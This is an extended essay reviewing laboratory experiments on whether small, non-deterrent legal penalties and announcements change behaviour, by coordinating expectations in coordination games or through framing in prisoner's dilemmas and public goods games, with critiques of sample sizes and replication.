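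Subjects may also have been trying to please the researchers. McAdams and Nadler raise this possibility because the moral language came from the researchers, and a subject who reads that Left will be punished can guess which choice they hope to see. Pleasing them lowers a subject's payoff in the dilemma but may not in the coordination game, so the desire to please could also produce the observed contrast. In their own later experiment, McAdams and Nadler did not mention rules or penalties, and in some sessions they had a fellow subject deliver the message.

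If a few people switched for any of these reasons, the others would still have had a selfish reason to follow them. Part of the jump could therefore be equilibrium selection even if risk aversion or politeness started it. Knowing when people switched would help test this. Fehr and Falk observe that subjects in experiments usually approach a new equilibrium gradually and rarely jump to it. If Bohnet and Cooter's subjects switched in the first round after the announcement, before seeing anyone else do so, they were not copying each other. But a few early switchers may have led the rest to follow if the move towards Right took several rounds.

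### What no effect can mean

Much of the argument rests on the prisoner's dilemma result, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many people took part. An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it had too few participants to detect one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of people cooperate in a dilemma without a penalty and that announcing one raises this to 40 per cent. An experiment with 50 people in each condition would find a difference significant at the usual 5 per cent level less than one time in five. Finding one four times in five would require about 350 people in each condition. An effect of 10 percentage points would matter to a government, but an ordinary laboratory experiment could easily miss it.

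In the coordination game, people who play together over several rounds influence each other, so four groups of ten that all move to Right are closer to four independent observations than to forty. A test that treated every person as independent would make the jump look more certain than it was.

An effect can be statistically significant in one game but not in another and still be of similar size in both. Showing that the announcement mattered more in the coordination game requires testing the difference between the two effects. The abstracts describe a jump in one game and no change in the others, which would be a large difference if the frequencies show the same pattern.

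The lack of any effect in the dilemma is also a little puzzling, because a game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can be a stag hunt for people who prefer to cooperate when others do. McAdams and Nadler use this point to explain why small fines raised contributions in an experiment by the economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld when players had voted for them. If some of Bohnet and Cooter's subjects had this preference, an announcement that raised expectations of cooperation should have led some of them to cooperate in the dilemma as well.

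Perhaps few of the subjects were like this, or the announcement did not persuade them that selfish players would cooperate. The second explanation is plausible, because a penalty that doesn't deter gives selfish players no reason to respond in a dilemma, and the others can work this out. In a coordination game, they can expect even selfish players to respond. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. It is hard to choose between these explanations without the frequencies, but the result suggests that the announcement had no large effect in the dilemma.

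### Publication and replication

No journal seems to have published the paper. The economics index EconPapers links two of Cooter's other working papers from the same period to later versions in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, but it lists only working papers for this one. IDEAS, a related index, also lists the 2001 working paper as the only other version of Bohnet and Cooter's paper.

Good working papers go unpublished for many reasons, and this one has had some influence. A year after the first version appeared, Fehr and Falk cited it for the idea that law can affect which equilibrium people reach by expressing values. But because no journal has accepted the paper, referees may never have had the chance to insist on extra controls or a fuller report of the tests. McAdams and Nadler's criticisms partly make up for that. They carry more weight because McAdams had himself proposed that law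 works by coordinating expectations, so he had good reason to welcome the result.

The experiment also seems never to have been directly replicated, meaning repeated with the same design and new subjects, so the contrast between the three games rests on a single unpublished experiment. IDEAS lists works citing Bohnet and Cooter up to 2025, and none has a title that describes it as a replication, though a paper with some other title could contain one. Several of the citing papers report experiments on sanctions, but experiments with different payoffs, wording or procedures can't show whether the original contrast would appear again.

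### A game without losers

Even if the result holds up, it comes from a game in which everyone wanted the same outcome. McAdams and Nadler argue that law more often deals with disputes in which obeying means one side wins and the other loses. Before a dispute arises, everyone may benefit from having a clear rule, but people have to decide whether to obey it once they know which side it favours.

They illustrate this with a game of Hawk/Dove. If both players give way, each gets 1, and if both insist, each loses 1. If only one insists, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. With nothing to guide them, the players have an equilibrium in which each insists half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If they let a coin toss decide who gives way, each earns 1 on average, so both would agree beforehand to follow the coin.

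Once the coin has landed, the player who must give way can expect only 0 if both follow it, compared with 0.5 without a coin. They may be tempted to ignore the result and hope that the other player backs down. Someone told to give way to a rival has a reason to resist even when the rule is clear. Nobody in Bohnet and Cooter's coordination game faced this temptation, because everyone was better off if everyone chose Right, both before and after the announcement. Choosing Right was still risky, so their subjects needed reassurance about each other, which the penalty may have supplied.

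## When announcements work in other coordination games, and when they fail

McAdams and Nadler tested whether a message that carried no penalty could settle a dispute that one side must lose, when people's only reason to obey it was that others might. In one version, the message came from a spinner.

### A spinner in a game of Hawk/Dove

The payoffs were the same as in the coin-toss example, in dollars. Each player gained 1 if both gave way and lost 1 if both insisted. If only one insisted, that player gained 2 and the other got 0. Ninety-five undergraduates played about nine rounds, with a different anonymous opponent each time.

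Some of them played without a message. For others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round to pick which player in each pair should insist and which should give way. In a third condition, a participant drawn by lot wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. In a fourth, the participants who had scored best in a quiz about a recent election wrote it. The researchers secretly dictated what these leaders wrote, so their recommendations matched the spinner's. Everyone who received a message knew they were free to ignore it.

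| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| **No message** | 51% |
| **Spinner** | 65% |
| **Leader drawn by lot** | 74% |
| **Leader with a high quiz score** | 76% |

The 51 per cent is the share of choices that happened to match the message that would have been sent. One would expect about half, because every message asked one player in a pair to insist and the other to give way.

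All three kinds of message had a statistically significant effect, but it is less clear that the source mattered. Leaders with high quiz scores did better than the spinner by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 25. Leaders drawn by lot did not clearly beat the spinner, and the two kinds of leader did about equally well. Each condition had only two sessions, so a single session in which participants followed the messages unusually often could account for much of the difference between a spinner and a leader.

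To have reason to follow the spinner, players only need to believe that their opponents are somewhat more likely than not to follow it too. Let *q* be the probability that the other player insists. Giving way has an average payoff of 1 − *q* and insisting has one of 2 − 3*q*, so giving way is better once *q* exceeds 1/2. If opponents follow the spinner 65 per cent of the time, a player picked to give way can expect 0.35 from doing so and only 0.05 from insisting. The player picked to insist also does better by following the spinner. A spinner might have much less effect in a game where players needed to be 80 or 90 per cent confident that their opponents would follow it.

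Conflict remained common even with the most effective message. If both roles follow it 76 per cent of the time, both players insist in about 18 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent when everyone insists half the time. Average earnings rise from 0.50 to about 0.64, but full compliance would raise them to 1.

McAdams and Nadler did not ask players what they expected of each other, so they could not rule out that the spinner worked only by putting one choice in people's minds. They did ask players to rate their opponents' fairness on a seven-point scale. Opponents who had followed the message averaged 5.3, and those who had not averaged 4.5. Ratings were especially low for opponents who insisted when the message was for them to give way. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people come to feel obliged to do whatever others expect of them in a coordination game, even when the expectation has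 an arbitrary source. If so, equilibrium selection can produce some of the moral disapproval that one might otherwise attribute to framing.

### A cat, a contract and a legal rule

McAdams and Nadler's first experiment used a spinner rather than a law, and it had no comparison game with a dominant choice. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) tested legal rules directly and added that comparison. However, its participants did not play for money. They read a story and reported what they would do.

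In the first story, the participant adopted a kitten, which was then stolen and sold to a stranger called Morgan, who bought it in good faith. The participant and Morgan both want the kitten, and each must decide whether to insist or give in without knowing the other's decision. Some participants learned that no court had ever ruled on such a case. Others learned that the kitten legally belonged to Morgan, but that neither side could afford to sue and the police would not get involved.

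Each outcome in the story had a money value. Insisting is worth $400 if Morgan gives in. Giving in is worth $100 if Morgan also gives in, and nothing if Morgan insists. If both insist in the Hawk/Dove version, the cat goes to a distant shelter that may destroy it, which counts as a loss of $200. If both insist in the prisoner's dilemma version, the cat goes to a responsible owner far away, which is worth $50. A participant in the Hawk/Dove version should therefore give in if the chance that Morgan will insist is above 60 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma version, insisting pays more whatever Morgan does.

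In the second story, the participant and another party had settled every term of a contract except the remedy if one side broke it, and each preferred a different remedy. Each had to write down one remedy, and there would be no contract if the two didn't match. In the coordination version, both would rather accept the other's remedy than have no contract. This is a battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to match but disagree about which match is better. In the comparison version, both would rather have no contract than accept the other's remedy. The legal rule favoured the other party, but it was only a default for contracts that didn't mention a remedy.

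| Share who insisted | No rule | Rule favouring the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, Hawk/Dove** | 44% | 27% |
| **Cat, prisoner's dilemma** | 66% | 64% |
| **Contract, coordination version** | 72% | 42% |
| **Contract, comparison version** | 90% | 78% |

In both stories, the rule had a significant effect in the coordination game but not in the other game. Bohnet and Cooter found the same contrast, though the stories used a different setting and no penalty. As with their results, the important question is whether the two effects differ from each other.

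In the cat story, the rule reduced insisting by 17 percentage points in one game and 2 in the other, a difference that was not significant. In the contract story, the reductions were 30 and 12 points. McAdams and Nadler report that this difference was significant, but that is hard to reconcile with their percentages. With 92 participants divided among four groups, the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points at best, so it could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two stories gives a gap of roughly 16 points with a standard error of about 9, which is suggestive but not significant by the usual standard.

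The comparison version of the contract story isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, though McAdams and Nadler call it one, because the parties gain nothing from mutual cooperation. If both give in, each writes down the other's preferred remedy, the two don't match, and they have no contract, just as if both had insisted. The comparison is still useful because insisting is the dominant strategy, so a change in expectations should make no difference.

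The dilemma version of the cat story is a better control than it may appear. Someone who is sure that Morgan will insist gains only $50 by insisting too, so even mild respect for the law might have led more participants to give in when the law favoured Morgan. Yet the law made almost no difference to how many did. In a pilot study that left out the money values, about a fifth of the people who read the dilemma version preferred giving in to having both sides insist, which made the game Hawk/Dove for them. If some participants in the main experiment felt the same way, the comparison understates the difference between the games.

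Some participants did not respond to the rule in either game. Those who said they had chosen what they deserved mostly insisted, regardless of the law or what might happen to the cat. People who are certain they are in the right may not be playing a coordination game, even if an outsider would describe their situation as one.

### When a sanction is bad news

So far the message has revealed nothing about whether the other players have been cooperating, because it came from a spinner. Real authorities often have that information, and people may wonder what prompted the authorities to act.

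Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, studied this problem with 243 participants in Siena. In each group of three, two workers each chose an effort level between 110 and 170. Each worker received the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own. The third player received a quarter of the lower effort, so all three were better off when both workers chose high effort. There were two rounds, and the workers did not learn each other's first-round effort before the second.

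In the second round, some groups faced a sanction of half a point for every point a worker's effort fell below 170. In one condition, the experimenters imposed it on every group. In another, the third player saw both workers' first-round efforts and then decided whether to pay 4 points to introduce it. The workers knew the third player had seen their efforts.

The sanction was non-deterrent in that it left the equilibria unchanged. With or without it, each worker's best choice was to match the other's effort. But it greatly lowered how confident a worker had to be in the partner's effort for working harder to be worthwhile. Without the sanction, an extra point of effort cost 0.85 and earned back 1 only if the partner worked at least that hard, so the worker had to be at least 85 per cent confident that the partner would. With the sanction, the extra point of effort also reduced the penalty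 by 0.5, so the net cost was 0.35 and 35 per cent confidence was enough.

When the experimenters imposed the sanction, effort rose much more than in groups without one. Workers also became more optimistic about their partners, though the evidence for this was weaker. Galbiati and colleagues asked workers directly what they expected, but the threshold fell so far that effort could have risen a good deal even if those expectations had not changed.

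When the third player chose the sanction, its effect depended on the worker's effort in the first round. Workers who had started with low effort raised it about as much as under an imposed sanction. For workers who had started with high effort, the sanction was significantly less effective than an imposed one and indistinguishable in effect from no sanction.

The likely reason is that each worker could infer from the sanction that her partner may have slacked. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the third player introduces a sanction in 90 per cent of groups where someone has slacked and in 5 per cent of groups where nobody has. A worker who tried hard was 90 per cent confident that her partner did too. When she sees a sanction that she did not cause, her confidence falls to one in three by Bayes' rule. The sanction also lowers the confidence she needs for high effort to pay, from 85 to 35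 per cent, but she is now just short of that. If she expects her partner to behave as before, high effort no longer pays. If the experimenters had imposed the same sanction on every group, she would still be 90 per cent confident, and high effort would still pay.

A worker who slacked learns nothing from the sanction, because his own low effort is enough to explain it, so he responds only to the loss it imposes on him.

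The hard workers were wrong to be pessimistic. The third players had not really been responding to low effort. The lower of the two first-round efforts averaged 135 in groups that received a sanction and 138 in groups that did not, a difference well within chance. The workers who had slacked also raised their effort once they faced a sanction. The hard workers lost confidence because they took the decision to sanction as a sign of low effort, when it was almost no evidence of that.

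Resentment could also explain the result, if hard workers felt insulted and cut back to punish the third player. Galbiati and colleagues think this unlikely, because the sanction cost the third player something and everyone stood to gain from higher effort. The sanction also fell hardest on slackers, who showed no sign of retaliating. Their explanation is persuasive, but the comparisons among hard workers rest on roughly ten to twenty independent observations per condition, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

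The researchers suspect the effect would be stronger outside the laboratory. In a pair, a slacker can assume that the sanction was aimed at him. In a town or an industry, an authority is unlikely to act because of one person, so even slackers may conclude that many others are slacking too.

### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

Authorities usually intervene after cooperation has already failed, when people have good reason to expect it to fail again. In *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, Masiliūnas (2017) deliberately created this situation with 72 people in groups of six. Each person chose between a safe option worth 60 points and a risky one worth 100 if enough group members chose it and 5 if they didn't.

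For the first 13 rounds, the risky option paid off only if all six players chose it, and every group gave up on it. Masiliūnas then reduced the requirement to five players for 15 rounds before restoring it to six for the last five. If a player thinks the others are equally and independently likely to take the risk, joining them is worthwhile when that probability is at least about 0.90 with six required, or 0.72 with five. A non-deterrent penalty on the safe option would also lower the probability needed.

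Players did not automatically see what the others had chosen. After choosing, they could reveal their choice to the group, which cost 2 points in half of the groups and 80 in the others, while keeping quiet cost 1. When the requirement fell to five, a similar number of people tried the risky option in both conditions. In the 2-point groups, everyone who tried it in that round revealed their choice, and three of the six groups went on to reach the better equilibrium. In the 80-point groups, only 40 per cent of those who tried it revealed their choice, and all six groups went back to the safe option.

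The groups that escaped were those where at least four members took the risk and revealed it as soon as the threshold fell. Other groups had several members willing to take the risk, but too few people knew about them. The lower threshold gave people a reason to try again, but they did not keep trying when they saw no sign that others were doing the same.

All three groups that escaped stayed in the better equilibrium after the requirement went back up to six. A temporary change in payoffs can therefore have a lasting effect, which matters to an authority that can't keep a penalty in place indefinitely. With six groups per condition, a split of three to none is not strong evidence by itself, but Masiliūnas also found significant differences in how many people chose the risky option.

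Experiments by the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper suggest the same thing. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) describes their small experimental firms, each with four workers who had fallen into low effort. A bonus for coordinating helped the workers recover, but a large bonus worked no better than a small one. When managers could also talk to their workers, communication was more effective than the bonus. These workers seem to have needed a reason to expect a change more than they needed a larger reward.

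### What the announcement must be like

These experiments suggest that a weak announcement is most likely to work if it is public and credible, points to one outcome, and doesn't imply that others have been misbehaving.

An announcement is credible if people expect others to act on it. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) gave the standard demonstration in *Credible assignments in coordination games*. They recommended a choice to pairs of players, with no penalty for ignoring it. They argued that a recommendation should at least describe a strict equilibrium, in which a player who departs alone does worse. When they recommended the best of three equilibria, 98 per cent of pairs reached it.

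That case was easy because the best equilibrium also required the least confidence in the other player. Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2006), in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, tested a stag hunt in which the better outcome was the riskier one. Most players failed to reach that outcome without a recommendation, but more than 90 per cent of pairs reached it when they received one.

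Recommendations are harder to make credible when people gain by ignoring them. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (Seely, van Huyck and Battalio, 2005) found it difficult to get groups of four contributing to a common fund to follow a recommendation of the best outcome for everyone. Recommendations can also fail in larger coordination games. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone earned, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit found that a recommendation worked when groups stayed the same, but only a bonus worked when the experimenters reshuffled them every round. Members of a stable group can see whether the others followed the recommendation and adjust, and each has a reason to set an example. When the groups keep changing, one person in each new group who doubts the recommendation is enough to ruin the result.

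How publicly people hear the recommendation can also matter. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave everyone the same written recommendation, and in some sessions an assistant also read it aloud. Even in stable groups, the recommendation succeeded only when it was read aloud. People who had it only in writing also knew that everyone else had a copy, but perhaps some doubted that the others had read it. Bangun and colleagues found no such difference in their two-player game, where each player has only one other person to worry about. For a town or an industry, it is safer to assume that publishing a rule is not enough and that people need to see others taking notice of it.

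Announcements can also conflict with one another. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Blume and Ortmann in which nine players each announced what they intended to do before choosing. The players all preferred the same outcome, but they reached it in every round in only one of eight sessions. A single recommendation would have been easier to agree on than nine statements of intent.

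A law often has to compete with habit. McAdams and Nadler give the example of a place where non-smokers have always put up with smokers. Even after a ban, a non-smoker who objects may back down, because both the smoker and the non-smoker expect the old custom to prevail and neither wants an argument. McAdams and Nadler also point out that a rule can't align expectations if people understand it differently. A ban on smoking in restaurants is clear enough for strangers to rely on, but if the rule were to be considerate, the smoker and the non-smoker would each think the other should give way.

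The risk of spreading bad news is the hardest to avoid, because authorities tend to act when they have seen a problem. Galbiati and colleagues suggest that a policymaker could announce that few people are breaking the rule, or that everyone is expected to comply, but they doubt that people would believe such announcements and did not test them. An authority might do better to decide on a penalty before it sees how people behave, or to introduce it on a date fixed long in advance. People would then have less reason to take the penalty as a sign that others are breaking the rule.

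## When small penalties change behaviour in dilemmas

A penalty too small to deter anyone should have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, and Bohnet and Cooter found none. Other researchers often found that small penalties changed behaviour in dilemmas. Some of these effects faded within a few rounds, and some weak penalties reduced cooperation.

Most of the researchers used a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each player receives some money and can keep it or put it into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

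### A penalty people vote for

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) had 102 students in St Gallen play such a game once, in anonymous groups of three. Each student had 20 points, worth about 45 cents each, and every point contributed paid half a point to each member of the group, including the contributor. Contributing all 20 therefore cost a player 10 points, whatever the others did. A student who contributed less than 20 lost 4 points under a mild penalty and 14 under a severe one, so only the severe penalty was large enough to deter a selfish player.

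The researchers imposed the penalties on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on whether their group should have each penalty, and the majority decided. Before learning the result, each voter stated what they would contribute for each way the other two group members might have voted.

| Penalty | Average contribution if imposed | If the group voted for it | If the group voted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
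| **None** | 30% | | |
| **Mild** | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| **Severe** | 93% | 96% | 15% |

Imposing the mild penalty made no significant difference to contributions, but it left the players poorer because about two-thirds of them paid it. Based on the reported contributions, the average student would have earned about 23 points without a penalty and 21 with the mild one, assuming the fines were not returned to the players.

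Groups that voted for the mild penalty contributed about three times as much as groups that rejected it. Part of that gap may come from the rejection itself, since voting down a penalty gives a group some reason to be pessimistic. A fairer comparison is between contributions under a penalty the group chose (64 per cent) and under the same penalty imposed by the researchers (38 per cent). That difference is still large, though chance alone would produce one like it about one time in 23.

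Students contributed far more when the group voted in the mild penalty than when it voted it down, however they had voted themselves. Those who had voted for it contributed 62 per cent of their points when it passed and only 17 per cent when it failed. Those who had voted against it contributed 68 and 23 per cent. The difference therefore can't be explained by cooperative people voting for penalties and contributing anyway. Students also expected the other two to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the mild penalty, and about 95 per cent if both had.

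Students who expected others to contribute more also contributed more. Tyran and Feld conclude that many were conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if they expect enough others to, even when they would do better by not cooperating. A vote for the penalty showed these people that others were willing to contribute. The vote may also have made the rule feel legitimate, which would explain equally well why students who had opposed it complied.

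### Stating an obligation

Tyran and Feld used neutral words and called the penalty a "deduction". Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, studied the effect of telling people what they ought to do. They kept the financial incentive to contribute constant and changed only the minimum contribution stated in the rules. Average contributions differed significantly with the stated minimum, but cooperation still declined over time. Unexpectedly raising the minimum made contributions recover for a while, whereas lowering it did not affect the decline.

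*Asymmetric Obligations* (Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2011) used a similar design with 156 students in Bonn. Each student played ten rounds with the same partner and had 100 tokens to spend per round. A contributed token paid 0.6 to each partner. In the instructions, each player was "obliged" to contribute a minimum, which was 80 tokens for some and 20 for others, but everyone could contribute less.

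In each round, a computer had a 1 in 12 chance of checking a player's contribution. If checked, the player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, this made each contributed token worth an extra 0.1, whatever the minimum was. Contributing a token therefore returned 0.7, compared with 1 for keeping it, so a selfish player would contribute nothing under either minimum.

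In the first round, pairs in which both players had a minimum of 80 contributed 150 tokens between them, compared with 106 for pairs in which both had a minimum of 20. The gap then narrowed, and over all ten rounds the averages were 117 and 103, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a third group of pairs, one player had the high minimum and the other the low one, and both knew it. This design separated the effect of a player's own obligation from the effect of the partner's.

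| First-round contribution | Partner's minimum is 80 | Partner's minimum is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own minimum is 80** | 75 | 74.5 |
| **Own minimum is 20** | 46 | 53 |

Players did not contribute more when their partner had the higher minimum, which suggests that the obligation didn't work by raising expectations. Those with a low minimum contributed slightly less in that case, though this difference could easily be chance. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch think that people feel bad about disobeying their own instructions, which would be a framing effect.

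Contributions in the last round fit that explanation. About half of the players with a minimum of 80 contributed less than 20, but only about 30 per cent of those with a minimum of 20 did. If breaking the rule feels equally bad however far one falls short, a player who has already decided to give less than 80 might as well give nothing, whereas a player with a minimum of 20 can avoid the bad feeling by giving just 20.

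The researchers did not ask players what they expected of their partners. Players who had no firm idea of what to give may also have taken 80, the only figure in front of them, as a starting point. That would also make a player's own minimum matter more than the partner's, even if guilt played no part.

An earlier experiment by Galbiati and Vertova (2007) suggests that obligations work both by coordinating what conditional cooperators believe about each other and by changing how much people want to cooperate. According to Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, Galbiati and Vertova also found that an obligation had no significant effect when no incentive accompanied it. A small penalty may therefore matter partly because people take a rule more seriously when breaking it has a consequence.

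### Making cooperation cheaper

A penalty too small to deter a selfish player still reduces how much a player gives up by cooperating. In Tyran and Feld's game, a player who contributed everything gave up 10 points without a penalty and 6 with the mild one. Someone willing to give up 8 points for the good of the group should therefore contribute everything under the mild penalty but not without it. This is ordinary deterrence, although the penalty counts as non-deterrent because the definition considers only self-interested players.

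Romaniuc (2015), in *What makes Law to change Behavior?*, tested small fines with and without a statement of what people should do. Players in groups of four could keep their tokens or contribute them, and each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member. The fine took 30 per cent of the tokens a player kept. Players still earned more from keeping a token (0.7) than from contributing it (0.4), but the fine cut the cost of contributing from 0.6 to 0.3.

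The fine alone raised cooperation, and the effect lasted. When Romaniuc combined it with a statement of what people should do, the effect was temporary, and moral messages without a fine did not raise cooperation. His explanation is that a stated norm discourages conditional cooperators by drawing attention to the gap between what people ought to do and what others are doing.

This seems to contradict what happened at the Israeli kindergartens, where parents apparently came to see a fine as a price and arrived later. Perhaps the parents already felt some obligation to be punctual, which a price could weaken. Students dividing tokens with strangers feel less obligation to begin with.

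The shape of the penalty may partly explain why Romaniuc's fine worked when Tyran and Feld's imposed penalty did not. Both experiments used neutral language, and both penalties greatly reduced what players lost by contributing. Tyran and Feld took 4 points from anyone who contributed less than 20, so a student who gave 15 was fined as much as one who gave nothing. Romaniuc's fine fell with each token contributed, so even a slightly generous player had a reason to give a little more.

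### When a weak penalty reduces cooperation

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people to decide whether to keep to an agreement on industrial emissions. In the first two of their three studies, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under no sanctions.

One argument is that a sanction can turn an ethical decision into a business decision. A person who might otherwise ask whether it is right to break the agreement may instead compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty. If the penalty is small, breaking the agreement looks sensible. A strong and inescapable sanction can also lead people to treat the decision as a business one, but without reducing cooperation, because complying then makes business sense.

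Some evidence from real firms is consistent with this. *Certainty of Punishment* examined the wastewater that American chemical plants discharged between 1995 and 2001, and found evidence that making punishment more certain or more severe can be counter-productive where enforcement is weak. Such field data need careful interpretation because regulators may pursue the plants that pollute most, and penalties will then correlate with pollution whatever their effect. Studies also disagree about whether sanctions make people less ethical. Sooy found that sanctions aimed at firms increased managers' awareness of the ethical side of a decision.

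Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, found that mild legal sanctions partly replaced people's own efforts to enforce a norm, but overall compliance rose and enforcement cost less. So if citizens scold each other less often after an authority introduces a fine, the fine was not necessarily a mistake.

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 estimates from experiments that used rewards or punishments in dilemmas. Punishment raised cooperation by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, a random person facing punishment would cooperate more than a random person not facing it about 69 per cent of the time. Punishment worked better in groups that stayed together than in groups that the researchers kept reshuffling.

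But this average combines weak penalties with severe ones, and fines from an experimenter with punishment by other players. It shows that Tenbrunsel and Messick's result is not typical of punishment in general, though a weak penalty could still reduce cooperation among people who already feel obliged to cooperate.

### Dilemmas in money and coordination games in values

Conditional cooperators may explain why small penalties sometimes work in dilemmas. In the earlier two-player dilemma, a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose some players feel guilty when they defect against a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad as losing 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 2.5 to them, so they would rather cooperate, but they still prefer to defect against a defector. The game is a stag hunt for these players,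 and they will cooperate if they think there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the other player will.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the population is selfish and feels no guilt. Selfish players always defect, so nobody has good reason to expect more than 70 per cent of people to cooperate. The conditional cooperators need to expect 80 per cent to cooperate, so they defect too, even if they trust each other completely.

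An expected penalty of 0.5 for defecting lowers the conditional cooperators' threshold from 80 to 60 per cent. Selfish players still defect, because they gain at least 1 by doing so. But if the conditional cooperators expect each other to cooperate, all of them will, which creates a new equilibrium in which 70 per cent of the population cooperates.

The penalty does not guarantee that people will reach the new equilibrium. Conditional cooperators who think only half of the population will cooperate still prefer to defect, so they need some reason to be more optimistic. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, the vote seems to have given them one. Students had no comparable evidence about each other when the researchers imposed the same penalty.

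The example also suggests a reason for Bohnet and Cooter's null result. If they offset the penalty there too, the threshold would have stayed roughly where it was, possibly above the share of people willing to cooperate. Dilemmas in which the penalty also reduces what people give up by cooperating are a different test.

Framing could produce much the same behaviour, because guilt about breaking a rule can affect a player's choice in the same way as guilt about cheating a partner. There is good evidence that laws can change what people consider acceptable. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) found this in experiments on numerical limits with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. An earlier version under the same title (Lane and Nosenzo), with about 800 people, reported that laws often but not always had this effect, and that its strength varied between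 situations.

These experiments measured people's judgments of acts in short stories, so they show that a law can change a norm, but they don't show how much people will give up to follow it. Lane and colleagues attribute their results to people's concern about what others will infer about their character. That motive is weaker when choices are anonymous, as they were in the experiments by Tyran and Feld and by Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch.

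### Telling the explanations apart

A person who dislikes breaking rules should respond to a penalty whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator should respond only if the penalty changes what others are likely to do or reduces how much they give up by cooperating. Researchers could test this by asking players how much they would contribute for each possible level of contributions by the rest of the group, first without a penalty and then with one. If the penalty works through framing, players' answers should rise. If it works through equilibrium selection, only their estimates of what the others will actually contribute should rise.

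The researchers would also need to offset the penalty, because a lower cost of cooperating would raise the answers too. Telling only one player about the penalty would be another useful test. That player might still come to see defecting as wrong, but would have no reason to think that anyone else had changed.

The existing experiments conflict. Tyran and Feld found that contributions rose with what students expected of each other, while Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch found that the partner's obligation made no difference. Both findings may be right for their own experiments. Tyran and Feld's design favoured an effect of expectations, because a vote gives players information about other people and the neutral wording expressed no disapproval. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch told each player what he or she was obliged to do, which made an effect of framing more likely.

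Even Tyran and Feld's data on expectations leave some doubt about whether expecting others to contribute makes people contribute more. The same students reported what they would contribute and what they thought others would contribute, and deciding to be generous may lead someone to assume that others are generous too.

Conditional cooperation could also be used to explain any result. If a small penalty changes behaviour in a dilemma, one can say that the players' values had turned the game into a stag hunt, and if it doesn't, that they hadn't. This would make Bohnet and Cooter's distinction between the two games untestable.

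Researchers can test whether a penalty works through expectations or framing by measuring people's preferences before announcing it. They can identify conditional cooperators and committed defectors from how they play without a penalty. If the penalty works through expectations, an offset penalty should change the choices of conditional cooperators who become more optimistic, but not those of committed defectors. If committed defectors also start to cooperate, framing is the better explanation. This distinction applies to payoffs as the players value them.

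That makes it less convenient for a lawmaker, who can often estimate how much money people stand to gain but seldom knows how many of them would cooperate if others did. The monetary payoffs are still useful because they show whether selfish people will ever cooperate. In a monetary dilemma they won't, and conditional cooperators who notice this may stop cooperating. This could be one reason the effects of stated obligations faded in the repeated experiments.

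### Repeated play and what people learn under a fine

Repetition can turn a dilemma into a coordination game even if everyone is selfish, because players can make their future cooperation depend on what the other player does now. In *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2024), 46 people played a repeated dilemma. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner. When a pairing ended, each player moved to a new partner. For each pairing, a computer chose at random whether every defection would carry a fine of 10.

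| Player's payoff in one round | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40 | 12 |
| **Defect without a fine** | 60 | 35 |
| **Defect with a fine** | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, even with the fine. But a pairing lasts four rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 160 on average. Without the fine, defecting throughout earns 60 in the first round and 35 in each later round, for an average total of 165. With the fine, defecting throughout earns only 125.

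Lasting cooperation narrowly fails to be an equilibrium without the fine. The fine therefore makes it one, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. A player choosing between these two plans should cooperate if the chance that the partner will start by cooperating is at least 27 per cent. So a penalty too small to deter anyone in a single meeting may be enough to make cooperation an equilibrium between people who expect to meet again.

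In the first round of a pairing, players cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the fine and 19 per cent without it. Cooperation under the fine fell as players gained experience, from 69 per cent in their first pairing to 41 per cent in their thirteenth.

The fine also made it harder for players to learn about each other, because someone who cooperates under a fine may only be avoiding it, whereas someone who cooperates without one is probably cooperative. In the early pairings, players cooperated with their next partner 69 per cent of the time if their last partner had cooperated without a fine, and 49 per cent of the time if their last partner had cooperated under one.

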